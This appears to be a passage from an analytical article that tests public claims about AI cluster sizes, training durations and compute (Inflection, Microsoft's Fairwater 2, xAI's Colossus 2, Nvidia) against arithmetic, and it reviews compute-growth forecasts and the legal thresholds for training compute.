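The speeds reported for the cluster in the press also depend on the number format. Tom's Hardware gave 1.474 exaflops and compared the cluster with Frontier, a government supercomputer used for science, while insideHPC gave 22 exaflops. Both figures are correct, because the first is for the 64-bit arithmetic used in scientific computing and the second is for the 16-bit arithmetic used in AI training. Dividing the total computation in a training run by the first figure would overestimate the training time 15-fold.

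### What Inflection trained

In November 2023 Inflection AI announced Inflection-2, which it had trained on 5,000 H100s in 8-bit arithmetic with about 10²⁵ FLOP, about half of GPT-4's estimated training compute. Inflection AI's *Inflection-2* (2023) does not give the duration, but at 15 to 30% of the chips' 8-bit peak, the run would have taken 39 to 78 days.

In the same announcement, Inflection invited engineers to join "as we scale 100x from here". The baseline was now Inflection-2, so a hundred times as much compute meant 10²⁷ FLOP, half of the earlier target. The company gave no deadline this time. A training run of that size would have taken about 3.6 years on the full cluster of 22,000 H100s.

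The Decoder's *AI startup Inflection's new LLM closes in on GPT-4* reports that Inflection trained its next model, Inflection-2.5, with 40% of GPT-4's FLOP. In March 2024, about six months into the 18-month period, Suleyman and most of his staff left for Microsoft. We can't know what Inflection would have trained on the finished cluster, but the arithmetic had ruled out the hundredfold claim from the start.

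No other developer is known to have reached a hundred times GPT-4's training compute by the end of the 18 months either. The largest known model in March 2025 was Grok 3, at 17 to 22 times GPT-4, depending on the Epoch AI estimate.

Suleyman also told Wiblin that the industry would be training models 1,000 times larger within three years, which means by September 2026. Grok 4, still the largest run with a published estimate at that date, used about 24 times GPT-4's training compute. GPT-6 Astra used about 41 times as much as GPT-4 if its run on 100,000 Blackwell GPUs lasted 100 days. The prediction is more accurate when measured in effective compute, because three years of threefold annual algorithmic progress multiply 41 by 27, which gives about 1,100. That figure depends on an assumed duration for Astra's run and a disputed rate of algorithmic progress.

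### Fairwater 2: ten times "what GPT-5 was trained with"

Patel's November 2025 interview with Satya Nadella included a tour of Fairwater 2, Microsoft's site near Atlanta. Scott Guthrie, who runs Microsoft's cloud and AI business, said on the tour that the site would "effectively be a 10x increase from what GPT-5 was trained with." Some reports credit the line to Nadella, who was also there.

Guthrie introduced the figure by saying that Microsoft had tried to multiply its training capacity by ten every 18 to 24 months, so it most naturally means a ratio of speeds between the new site and the cluster that OpenAI used for GPT-5. The missing number is then the older cluster's speed. Lee's estimate of 23 GPT-4-sized runs a month implies an effective speed of about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the finished Atlanta site. A tenth of that speed would require about 47,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, which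 is a believable size for a cluster of that period.

His words could also refer to training compute. If GPT-5 used about a fifth as much as Grok 4, as Ho suggested, ten times GPT-5's compute would be 10²⁷ FLOP. The finished site could do that in about two months, so the claim is also feasible on this reading.

GPT-5 is an unclear baseline, however, because OpenAI reportedly built it on the older GPT-4o. Guthrie didn't say whether "what GPT-5 was trained with" means only the hardware used for that later training or also includes the cluster that pretrained GPT-4o.

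It is also unclear how much of Fairwater Guthrie was counting in the tenfold figure. Patel describes a group of linked Fairwater buildings with a combined capacity of more than 2 gigawatts. A second Atlanta building, Fairwater 4, was under construction nearby, and others were being built in Wisconsin. Guthrie was standing in one building when he said "this", so the figure probably describes Fairwater 2 alone.

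| Reading of "10x" | Missing quantity | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of Fairwater 2 against GPT-5's cluster | Speed of the older cluster | About 47,000 H100s |
| Training compute against GPT-5's | Duration on the whole site | About 62 days |
| Training compute, with a quarter of the site available | Duration | About 250 days |

Nadella's comments on the tour make the last row relevant. He said Microsoft would use the site for training, generating data and serving users, and that no one use would occupy it forever. He also said he did not want to build everything for one generation of chips, because Nvidia's next designs would need different power and cooling. Later buildings may therefore contain chips that are hard to combine with Fairwater 2's in one training run.

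The site was unfinished at the time. Guthrie showed his visitors a section of the building with no servers and declined to say how many such sections there were. He was accurate in saying "would", because the tenfold increase depended on equipment Microsoft had not yet installed.

*An Atlanta computing hall built for an estimated 304,279 chips* (Rojas, 2026) gives a later, outside estimate of the chip count for a building that appears to be Fairwater 2. The estimate is given to six digits, which suggests that it was calculated, perhaps from the site's power supply, rather than based on a count of installed chips. If all the chips are Blackwell GPUs running at 40% of their 16-bit peak, the site is about 1.6 times as fast as Lee's figure implies, and 10²⁷ FLOP would take 38 days.

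Rojas also reports that the building has no backup generators or battery room and relies on a local grid with 99.99% availability, which allows about 53 minutes without power a year. Such outages are a minor problem for a training run compared with chip failures. At the failure rate Meta recorded for Llama 3, a run on 304,000 chips would be unexpectedly interrupted every ten minutes.

By June 2026 the Atlanta site was operating and connected to its counterpart in Wisconsin, according to ServerNews' *ЦОД проекта Fairwater заработал в Висконсине*. Later that month Microsoft said it had finished building the Wisconsin data centre, a little over two years after announcing it (ServerNews, *Microsoft запустила свой самый мощный ИИ ЦОД Fairwater в Висконсине*, 2026). Microsoft does not appear to have said when every section of Fairwater 2 was in service.

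Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI appears to have named a model trained there. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, a month after the tour. Wccftech reports that OpenAI credited Azure data centres with H100s, H200s and GB200s, but OpenAI didn't name a site. It trained GPT-6 Astra in Texas. Microsoft's own MAI-Thinking-1 used an estimated 8,192 B200s, less than 3% of the chips that Rojas reports for Atlanta.

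Guthrie's claim is therefore plausible as a statement about hardware, but no known model provides evidence for or against it. OpenAI's next large model came from a different site, so the claim would have misled anyone who took it in November 2025 as a hint that the model would come from Atlanta.

### Colossus 2: seven models and 10 trillion parameters

In spring 2026 Elon Musk said that Colossus 2, the newer of his large data centres in Memphis, was training seven models at once, the largest with 10 trillion parameters. His AI company, xAI, became SpaceXAI after SpaceX bought it in February 2026 and, by the end of the year, SpaceXSI, the name used in Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

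alby13 (2026), a blog whose articles are written with the help of AI, adds that Musk expected pretraining of the largest model to take about two months. It identifies that model as Grok 5 and calls it a 20-fold increase over Grok 4.20, which had 500 billion parameters. The blog is a weak source, so the two months should count as a rumour. But the figure is worth testing, because it supplies the duration that most claims leave out.

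The 20-fold increase is in parameters, and the claim doesn't include the number of active parameters or training tokens. The table covers four possible designs. The sparse designs are assumed to have the same share of active parameters as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, 3.7%, which gives 370 billion active parameters. The last column shows how many Blackwell GPUs each run would need to finish in 60 days at 40% of their 16-bit peak.

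| Design of the 10-trillion-parameter model | Training compute | GPUs needed for 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, 30 trillion tokens | 6.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 13,000 |
| Sparse, 100 trillion tokens | 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 43,000 |
| Dense, 30 trillion tokens | 1.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 350,000 |
| Dense, 200 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 2.3 million |

The headline "10 trillion parameters" would be accurate for all four designs, but their training compute would differ widely. The first would take less than a seventh of Grok 4's training compute. The last, which follows the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, would take 24 times as much as Grok 4.

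### How many chips Colossus 2 had

Musk's plans for the site were public well before the claim. In a 2025 post quoted in TweakTown's *Elon Musk*, he said it would get 550,000 GB200s and GB300s. TweakTown's summary also contains the kind of mistake that readers can find using the five questions. It gives xAI's five-year target as 50 million H100-equivalents and 200 exaflops. At 16 bits, 200 exaflops is the peak speed of about 200,000 H100s, so the two figures differ by a factor of 250.

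In January 2026 Musk announced that Colossus 2 had become the first gigawatt-scale training cluster and would reach 1.5 gigawatts by April. 24.KG's *Компания Маска первая в мире преодолела порог в 1 гигаватт вычислений* repeats the claim but also reports that seven gas turbines of 35 megawatts each were supporting the site. Together they produce 245 megawatts, about a quarter of the claimed gigawatt. xAI had other sources of power, including a disused power station it had bought in Mississippi, so the turbines may not have been the whole supply. Musk may also have been counting capacity that was built but not yet running.

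*Musk and Colossus* (Heffernan, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate from September 2026 of 1.29 gigawatts and 670,000 chips for the Memphis campus, or about 1.9 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, the earlier 245 megawatts would run about 127,000 chips.

Based on the same estimate, the April target seems to have slipped. If the 1.29 gigawatts include Colossus 1, which drew about 300 megawatts according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, Colossus 2 had just under a gigawatt for its computing equipment in September. Cooling and other overheads would raise the site's total, though probably not to 1.5 gigawatts.

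A second clue is the internal memo reported by The Information, which described a fleet of about 500,000 GPUs. Subtracting the 220,000 at Colossus 1 leaves about 280,000 for Colossus 2 and any other sites. The next table shows what these numbers of Blackwell chips could do in 60 days, at the usual utilisation and at the 11% in the memo.

| Chips at Colossus 2 | 60 days at 40% | 60 days at 11% |
|---|---|---|
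| 127,000, on the power of the seven turbines | 6.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 280,000, the fleet without Colossus 1 | 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 4.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 550,000, the planned total | 2.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 7.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

Training a sparse model on 30 trillion tokens would have taken no more than two months in every case, even with only half the chips. If seven models had shared 280,000 chips equally at 40% utilisation, it would have taken about 19 days. Training the dense model on 30 trillion tokens within two months would have required most of the planned 550,000 chips, leaving few for the other six models, and the largest design could not have been trained in that time.

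The rumoured two months are therefore credible for a sparse model, the kind nearly all developers now build at this size. Musk's claim is easier to reconcile with the arithmetic than Suleyman's was, mainly because a model can have the stated number of parameters without needing much computation.

### Which models appeared

If the 10-trillion-parameter run began in early April and took two months, pretraining finished in early June. If reinforcement learning (RL) and testing then took a month each, as in the fast timeline for a Colossus-like site, the model would have appeared in August.

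SpaceXAI released smaller updates instead. Grok 4.5 became publicly available on 9 July, according to PYMNTS's *SpaceX Readies Expansion of Grok AI Model* (2026). Grok 4.6 followed on 12 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026). Musk had promised Grok 4.7 for 12 September but postponed it by a few days, probably because of a fault in its reinforcement learning. The training had penalised long answers too heavily, so the model gave up early on hard tasks and did not check its work properly.

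The next large run was Grok 4.8, with 2.5 trillion parameters. 凤凰网's *马斯克：Grok 4.8模型本周完成训练，参数量2.5万亿* (2026) reports that Musk said on 14 September that the model would finish training that week and move on to RL. Eight weeks later it was still in RL. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* reports that on 10 November Musk called the model "not yet incredible" and planned a limited release later that week. He expected Grok 5 to surpass Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 within two or three months, by January or February 2027.

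| Model | Status |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | Public on 9 July 2026 |
| Grok 4.6 | Released on 12 August |
| Grok 4.7 | Promised for 12 September, then postponed by a few days |
| Grok 4.8 (2.5 trillion parameters) | Pretraining due to end in mid-September; in RL on 10 November |
| Grok 5 (10 trillion parameters, according to alby13) | Expected by Musk in early 2027 |

By the start of December 2026, eight months after the claim, no Grok model with 10 trillion parameters appears to have been released. If Musk's latest estimate holds, Grok 5 will be released nine to eleven months after he described the run, compared with a reported two months for pretraining.

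Low utilisation could explain much of the gap. A run planned for 60 days at 40% utilisation would take 218 days at 11% and end in mid-November. This explanation is speculative, because the 11% was a company-wide average that included experiments, and SpaceXAI has not said when Grok 5's pretraining began or ended.

Musk's explanation for the timing of Grok 4.8 was software and data work, which a larger cluster would not have sped up. In a post quoted in The News International's *Elon Musk announces Grok 4.8 featuring a full C++ stack rewrite*, he wrote that the company had rewritten all its software for RL and for running models, "which took some extra time." The examples used to teach the model to follow instructions had also needed a lot of cleaning.

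*Почти 1 ГВт дополнительной мощности для крупнейшего в мире суперкомпьютера* (2026) reports that, as of late November, Colossus 2 had just been connected to the 500-kilovolt network of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, for nearly a gigawatt of additional supply. Until then the site had relied largely on its own gas turbines. At 1.9 kilowatts per chip, a gigawatt could run about half a million more chips, or SpaceXSI could use some of it to replace the turbines. The connection came too late to help the runs that Musk described in the spring.

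On a charitable reading, Musk was describing work in progress and did not promise a release date for the largest model. Developers start many training runs that never become products, and a model can be called "in training" on the first day of its run. The claim was good evidence that the company intended to build a very large sparse model, but it gave little reason to expect a release in 2026.

### Nvidia's 90-day model

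Chip makers sometimes state a training time. At Nvidia's developer conference in March 2024, Jensen Huang said that training a model with 1.8 trillion parameters would take 90 days on 8,000 Hopper GPUs (the generation that includes the H100) or on 2,000 of the new Blackwell GPUs. Nvidia later projected that Rubin would need a quarter as many GPUs as Blackwell, which would mean about 500 for the same job.

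The chip counts and duration are known, but the training compute, number format and utilisation are not. The parameter count matches leaked descriptions of GPT-4, so Epoch AI's estimate for that model, 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is a reasonable guess for the training compute. Dividing this estimate by the FLOP the chips could perform in 90 days at their dense peak gives the implied utilisation.

| Chips for the 90-day run | Share of 16-bit peak | Share of 8-bit peak | Share of 4-bit peak |
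|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 Hopper | 34% | 17% | none |
| 2,000 Blackwell (GB200) | 54% | 27% | 14% |
| 500 Rubin | 135% | 31% | 15% |

The Hopper row is realistic, because it almost matches Meta's 16-bit result for Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek's 8-bit result.

The Blackwell figure is harder to achieve. At 16 bits it would require 54% utilisation, above the 30 to 45% that large H100 runs achieve. At 8 bits it would require 27%, near the top of the plausible range. Nvidia probably compared Hopper and Blackwell in different formats, or expected better software on the newer chip. A developer that already trains in 8 bits on Hopper, and gets the same 17% utilisation on Blackwell, would need about 3,200 of the new GPUs to finish in 90 days, or 143 days with 2,000.

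The figure in the Rubin row is achievable only in a lower-precision number format. At 8 bits, it requires 31% utilisation, which would be a good result even on Hopper.

Scaling up these claims can overstate what a larger cluster would do. If 2,000 Blackwell GPUs can do GPT-4's training in 90 days, 100,000 should do 50 times as much in the same time, or about 10²⁷ FLOP. At 40% of their 16-bit peak, they would do a quarter less. The larger cluster would also have 50 times as many chip failures and far more communication, which have little effect in Nvidia's small example.

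Some training times that chip makers publish cover only a small fraction of a full training run. NVIDIA reports a "time-to-train record" of 10 minutes for Llama 3.1 405B on more than 5,000 Blackwell GPUs. The result comes from MLPerf, an industry benchmark that measures how long a system takes to bring the model to a set score. Even at the GB300's peak 4-bit speed, 5,000 GPUs could do only about 4.5 × 10²² FLOP in 10 minutes, roughly a thousandth of what Meta used to train the model.

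Inflection AI's *Announcing our collaboration with NVIDIA and CoreWeave on MLPerf* reports that in June 2023 the company's cluster, then just over 3,500 H100s, was the fastest on the same benchmark's test for large language models. The test, which was based on GPT-3, took 11 minutes, while repeating GPT-3's full training on the same chips at 40% utilisation would have taken two and a half days. A full training run of Llama 3.1 405B on 5,000 Blackwell GPUs would take about 88 days.

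## Forecasting when larger models will arrive

A forecaster can estimate a model's release date from a cluster plan by adding up the stages between the last delivery of chips and the release. Jensen Huang says 400,000 Blackwell GPUs are on the way. At 40% of their 16-bit peak, they deliver 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, so a pretraining run with 100 times GPT-4's training compute would take 61 days. Testing the cluster takes another half a month in the fast timeline for a site like Colossus 1, and reinforcement learning (RL), safety tests and release take another two months. The model would then appear about four and a half months after the chips. If the run gets only a quarter of the chips, pretraining takes eight months and the model appears about ten and a half months after the chips.

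PC Gamer's article on Huang's plan gives no installation date, and plans for later years are usually vaguer. Forecasters therefore also extrapolate from how fast training compute has grown.

### Chips, speed and duration

Epoch AI fitted separate trends to the number of chips, the speed of each chip and the duration of large training runs since 2018. The three quantities multiply, so each one's share of the growth is the logarithm of its growth factor divided by the sum of the three logarithms.

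| What grew | Growth per year | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 41% |
| Duration of the run | 1.53× | 33% |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41× | 27% |

Together, these rates multiply to 3.6× a year. Epoch AI also measured training compute directly and found that it grew 4.2× a year. It attributes the gap to models for which one of the numbers is missing. Utilisation also seems to have risen by about 1.1× a year, but only 22 models had an estimate, so Epoch AI left it out.

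If training duration stopped growing, the other two factors would still increase training compute by 2.4× a year. Epoch AI's newer figures for frontier language models are higher. Epoch estimates that training compute has grown about 5× a year since 2020 and duration 1.4× a year, which leaves 3.6× for everything else.

The largest training runs with known durations have already stopped getting longer. GPT-4 and Grok 3, 23 months apart, had runs of about the same length. Over that period, effective cluster speed rose about 4.4× a year, which made up for the lack of growth in duration.

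Epoch AI expects training compute to grow more slowly after about 2027, when the fitted trend in run length reaches the nine-month limit and runs stop getting longer. Developers could offset this by building clusters faster or spreading runs over more of them. If chip speed grows 1.41× a year and run length stays flat, the number of chips in the largest run must grow 3.5× a year to sustain fivefold annual growth in compute. If run length also grows 1.4× a year, 2.5× is enough.

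Single sites have grown a little more slowly. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page reports that the record for computing capacity in one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3× a year. To reach 5× a year, a developer would have to link about 50% more record-size sites each year, which means two sites after 20 months and four after 40.

OpenAI had to link clusters for GPT-4.5. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes by Glenn K. Lockwood, quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that the team was "aiming for another 10x jump" and that no single cluster had enough computing power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) says that power needs may also lead companies to spread runs over several locations. It found that the performance of the leading company-owned systems grew 2.7× a year, and it notes that a 9-gigawatt system would need as much power as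 nine nuclear reactors supply, more than any existing industrial site uses.

### The supply of chips

Linking sites lets one run use more of the world's chips without adding to the supply. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew roughly 6×, when the first H100s arrived and ChatGPT had just set off a rush for capacity. That surge helps explain how xAI could build a much faster cluster than GPT-4's in under two years.

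Epoch AI sees some signs that growth has slowed further since 2024, but they are not statistically significant. They may also reflect a gap between chip generations, because Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July.

When sales grow steadily at 2.5× a year, the total stock soon grows at the same rate, because chips from the latest 12 months always make up about 60% of it. The 2.5× includes both faster chips and more of them. So if training runs use a constant share of the stock, for a constant time and at constant utilisation, their compute can grow by at most 2.5× a year.

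| Assumption about the largest run | Growth per year | Time to grow tenfold | Time to grow a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent trend continues | 5× | 17 months | 34 months |
| Recent trend without longer runs | 3.6× | 22 months | 43 months |
| Largest single site, fixed duration | 3.3× | 23 months | 47 months |
| Constant share of the world's chips, fixed duration | 2.5× | 30 months | 60 months |

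Training runs can grow faster than the world's stock of AI chips for a while by using a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, published in January 2026, counted more than 15 million H100-equivalents worldwide. At a growth rate of 2.5× a year, the stock would reach about 24 million by mid-2026. The 100,000 Blackwell GPUs behind GPT-6 Astra equal 250,000 H100s, or about 1% of that total. If the largest run grew 5× a year while the stock grew 2.5×, the run's share would double every year, from 1% to 100% in six and a half years.

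The practical limit comes much sooner because no company owns all the chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025, or 10 to 15% of the world's AI compute. If a company had 15% of the world's compute and used 40% of its chips for one training run, that run would use 6% of the world's capacity. With fivefold growth, a single run's share would rise from 1% to 6% in about two and a half years.

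A leading developer could then raise its share of the stock of chips further, leaving fewer for everyone else. Epoch AI argues that once that share stops rising, scaling at the old rate requires the whole industry to build faster. Companies already spend close to $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure, so Epoch AI thinks building faster would require dramatic economic changes.

### What a GPT number says about compute

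Forecasters often refer to a "GPT-6-sized" model or a "GPT-7 cluster" as if the numbers were units of computation, which they roughly were for the early models. The table compares each model with the previous whole-numbered GPT. The GPT-2 figure comes from Transformer's statement that 10²⁷ FLOP would be enough to train GPT-2 a million times.

| Model | Estimated training compute | Multiple of the previous whole number |
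|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 10²¹ FLOP | |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP | 310 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 68 |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | 6.4 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 3 to 14 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | about 10²⁶ FLOP | 5 |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | 8.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, if the run took 100 days | 9 |

The lower figure for GPT-4.5 comes from Epoch AI, and the higher one from Dean (2025) in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of very rapid AI progress. He inferred that OpenAI had done one pretraining run of about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2024, using 100,000 H100s for four months, and that run probably produced GPT-4.5.

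Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) supports a figure closer to Dean's. Anson Ho suggested that GPT-5 took about a fifth of Grok 4's training compute, in which case it would have used 10²⁶ FLOP. If GPT-4.5 used more than that, the estimate of 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4.5 is too low. The article also suggests that GPT-4.5 probably cost only slightly less to train than Grok 4, at around $500 million.

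Epoch AI's main explanation for GPT-5 is that RL had become a much better investment than pretraining. Developers had typically spent a hundred times as much on pretraining as on all later training. From about September 2024, new methods for training reasoning models let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch AI's illustration, spending on pretraining falls from $200 million to $20 million, while spending on later training stays at $2 million. The factor of ten is a rough estimate and varies by benchmark.

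Epoch AI argues that applying the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself would have taken OpenAI too long. RL on a large new model needs many experiments, each slower and more expensive than on a small one, and OpenAI didn't have enough suitable tasks and data. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were better at coding than OpenAI's, and people had been expecting a "GPT-5" since at least November 2023. GPT-4.5 was probably an earlier attempt at that model.

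Epoch AI used the same reasoning to forecast in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. Scaling up RL added little to total training compute only while RL was a tiny part of it. By one estimate, RL compute could grow tenfold every four months. At that rate, an RL budget that started at 1% of pretraining compute would match it in eight months. After that, tripling RL compute would mean a large increase in the total. Epoch AI named a shortage of good data and RL tasks as the main risk to the forecast.

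GPT-6 Astra probably bore this out. Axios reported OpenAI's claim that Astra came from its largest-ever training run. That could refer to the number of GPUs, but at 40% utilisation those GPUs would have passed the lower compute estimate for GPT-4.5 in about a week and the higher one in 35 days. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement mentions "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" but gives no compute figure. Greg Brockman would not tell Stratechery whether Astra was a new pretraining run, but said that much of the compute went into safety and alignment. OpenAI also used other models to supervise the training, and outsiders can't tell how much of the cluster's compute that used.

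By the old pattern, GPT-6 would have needed 10,000 times GPT-4's training compute, or 2.1 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Astra's cluster would take 66 years to do that much computation. If the compute used in the largest training runs grew fivefold each year from GPT-4's release, it would reach that level near the end of 2028.

Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that releasing a model a hundred times larger every two years would require capacity to grow tenfold each year, which he called unrealistic. He thought a hundredfold step every three years might be feasible, with fivefold growth a year. If capacity grows at the same rate as chip supply, 2.5× a year, each hundredfold step takes five years.

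Astra also falls short of the general trend for frontier models. Grok 3, at Epoch AI's higher estimate of 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, almost exactly matched growth of 5× a year from GPT-4. At that rate, the largest run would have reached about 5.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by September 2026, which would have taken Astra's GPUs 21 months. Either growth has slowed sharply or some developer has done a much larger run without revealing its size. Anthropic and Google publish too little to rule out the second possibility.

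### AI 2027's training runs

Dean's supplement shows every step from chip production to training runs, so readers can check each assumption separately. It projects the world's stock of AI chips, the leading company's share of them, and the fraction of that share used for training. The models belong to a fictional company, OpenBrain.

| Model | Training period | H100-equivalents in the run | Training compute |
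|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-0 | October 2024 to May 2025 | 240,000 | 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Agent-1 | July 2025 to February 2026 | 650,000 | 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Agent-2 | April 2026 to March 2027 | 1.9 million | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP |

For Agent-1, Dean assumes that the company uses 9% of a stock of 18 million H100-equivalents and puts 40% of its share into training. The run lasts about seven months, more than twice as long as the three-month runs of GPT-4 and Grok 3. Dean uses a utilisation of 30% in one table and 40% in a figure, and both give roughly 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

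If one of these assumptions is too optimistic, the run delivers less computation and the company has to wait for its capacity to grow:

**delay in years = ln(shortfall) ÷ ln(yearly growth in capacity)**

The shortfall is how many times faster the cluster would need to be. Dean expects the leading company's compute to grow 3.4× a year. The next table shows how much later the company would finish a model with Agent-1's training compute when one assumption is changed at a time.

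| Change | Training compute with Dean's chips | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 30% utilisation instead of 40% | 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 3 months |
| A 90-day run instead of seven months | 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 6 months |
| 10% of the company's compute instead of 40% | 10²⁷ FLOP | 14 months |

The delay for the 90-day run would be more than eight months, but a shorter run finishes sooner after it starts. All the delays get longer when capacity grows more slowly. At 2.5× a year, the fourfold shortfall in the last row causes an 18-month delay.

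The first half of Dean's forecast has held up well. He expected 18 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI counted more than 15 million. He forecast a 9% share for the leading company, which is slightly below Epoch AI's range for OpenAI. At current growth rates, the total would reach about 94 million by the end of 2027, and he forecast 100 million.

Training runs have been much smaller than Dean projected. Astra came out about half a year after Agent-1 was due to finish training, and used 250,000 H100-equivalents, compared with the 650,000 he projected for Agent-1. His most likely mistake was the 40% share of compute he assigned to training. He estimated that research experiments used 4% of OpenAI's compute in 2024, but Epoch AI later concluded from media reports that they had used most of it. He had labelled this part of the supplement "a best guess not an informed forecast."

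### Counting models above 10²⁶ FLOP

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts the number of large models as well as the date of the first. It estimates the compute used in each year's largest training run by multiplying the money spent on the largest cluster, the chips' performance per dollar and the length of the run. It then estimates how many models will use smaller amounts of compute, based on the pattern since 2010.

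The forecast starts from a 100-day training run, and in the median case runs lengthen by 13% a year. Utilisation ranges from 20% to 60%, based on Epoch AI's historical data. The forecast also varies the H100's peak speed, from its 16-bit rate to its 8-bit rate, because the number format is uncertain. It has no separate factor for the final run's share of the cluster, so it assumes in effect that the whole cluster works on one model.

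| Scenario | Largest cluster in 2030 | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027 | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030 | First model above 10²⁸ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | about 10 | 61 | 2029 |
| Median | $200 billion | about 30 | 235 | 2028 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | about 80 | 528 | 2027 |

Keeping every run at 100 days would delay the median date for 10²⁸ FLOP by about three months. If the largest run used only a quarter of its cluster, the delay would be 11 months at the forecast's growth rate of 4.6× a year. The model counts for 2030 depend more on how many models developers publish, because 10²⁶ FLOP would be an ordinary size by then.

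Epoch AI also checked the scenarios against electricity supply. The first version of the median scenario needed too much power in 2030, so Epoch AI cut the largest cluster from about $300 billion to $200 billion. In the revised version, AI training still uses around 50 gigawatts, half of the power Epoch AI expected to be available for AI worldwide.

The early counts are hard to check because developers of the leading 2026 models have not published their training compute. Epoch AI's forecast covers models that become publicly known and counts a base model and its later RL versions as one model.

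### Compute thresholds in law

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. It also required reports on clusters with a theoretical maximum above 10²⁰ FLOP/s. A cluster with a maximum of 10²⁰ FLOP/s would take a million seconds (11.6 days) at full speed to train a 10²⁶ FLOP model, or 29 days at 40% utilisation.

The two thresholds covered different developers. The 22,000 H100s that Inflection planned have a combined 16-bit peak well below the cluster threshold, but they could train a reportable model in about 130 days. Conversely, a company with a reportable cluster might use it only to train smaller models or answer users' requests.

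The order did not specify a number format for the cluster threshold. Reaching it takes 100,000 H100s or 40,000 GB200s at 16 bits, but only 10,000 GB200s at the dense 4-bit rate. If those 10,000 chips trained at 40% of their 16-bit peak, they would need 116 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Grok 3, the first model that Epoch AI estimates to have passed 10²⁶ FLOP, came out a month later. Growth of 5× a year from GPT-4 would have put the first such model in March 2024, 11 months too early, even though Grok 3's total compute was on the trend. The largest training run to date grows in jumps, so a smooth trend can give the right long-run growth rate and still be a year off on when a model will pass a particular threshold.

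No federal threshold appears to have replaced the one in the order. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That total includes fine-tuning and RL done after the original training run, so a developer can exceed the threshold by continuing to train an existing model.

The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, above which a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk. The duties for such models have applied since August 2025. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. The example cluster of 100,000 H100s would reach it in less than three days, so a developer with a cluster of that size will usually know before a run starts that it will cross the threshold.

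Neither law sets a reporting threshold for the speed of a cluster. Epoch AI warns that regulators who use a fixed training-compute threshold will have to either deal with a rapidly growing number of models or raise the threshold over time. To keep pace with the largest runs, the threshold would have to rise tenfold every 17 months if the historical trend continued, or every 30 months if training compute grew only as fast as the supply of chips.
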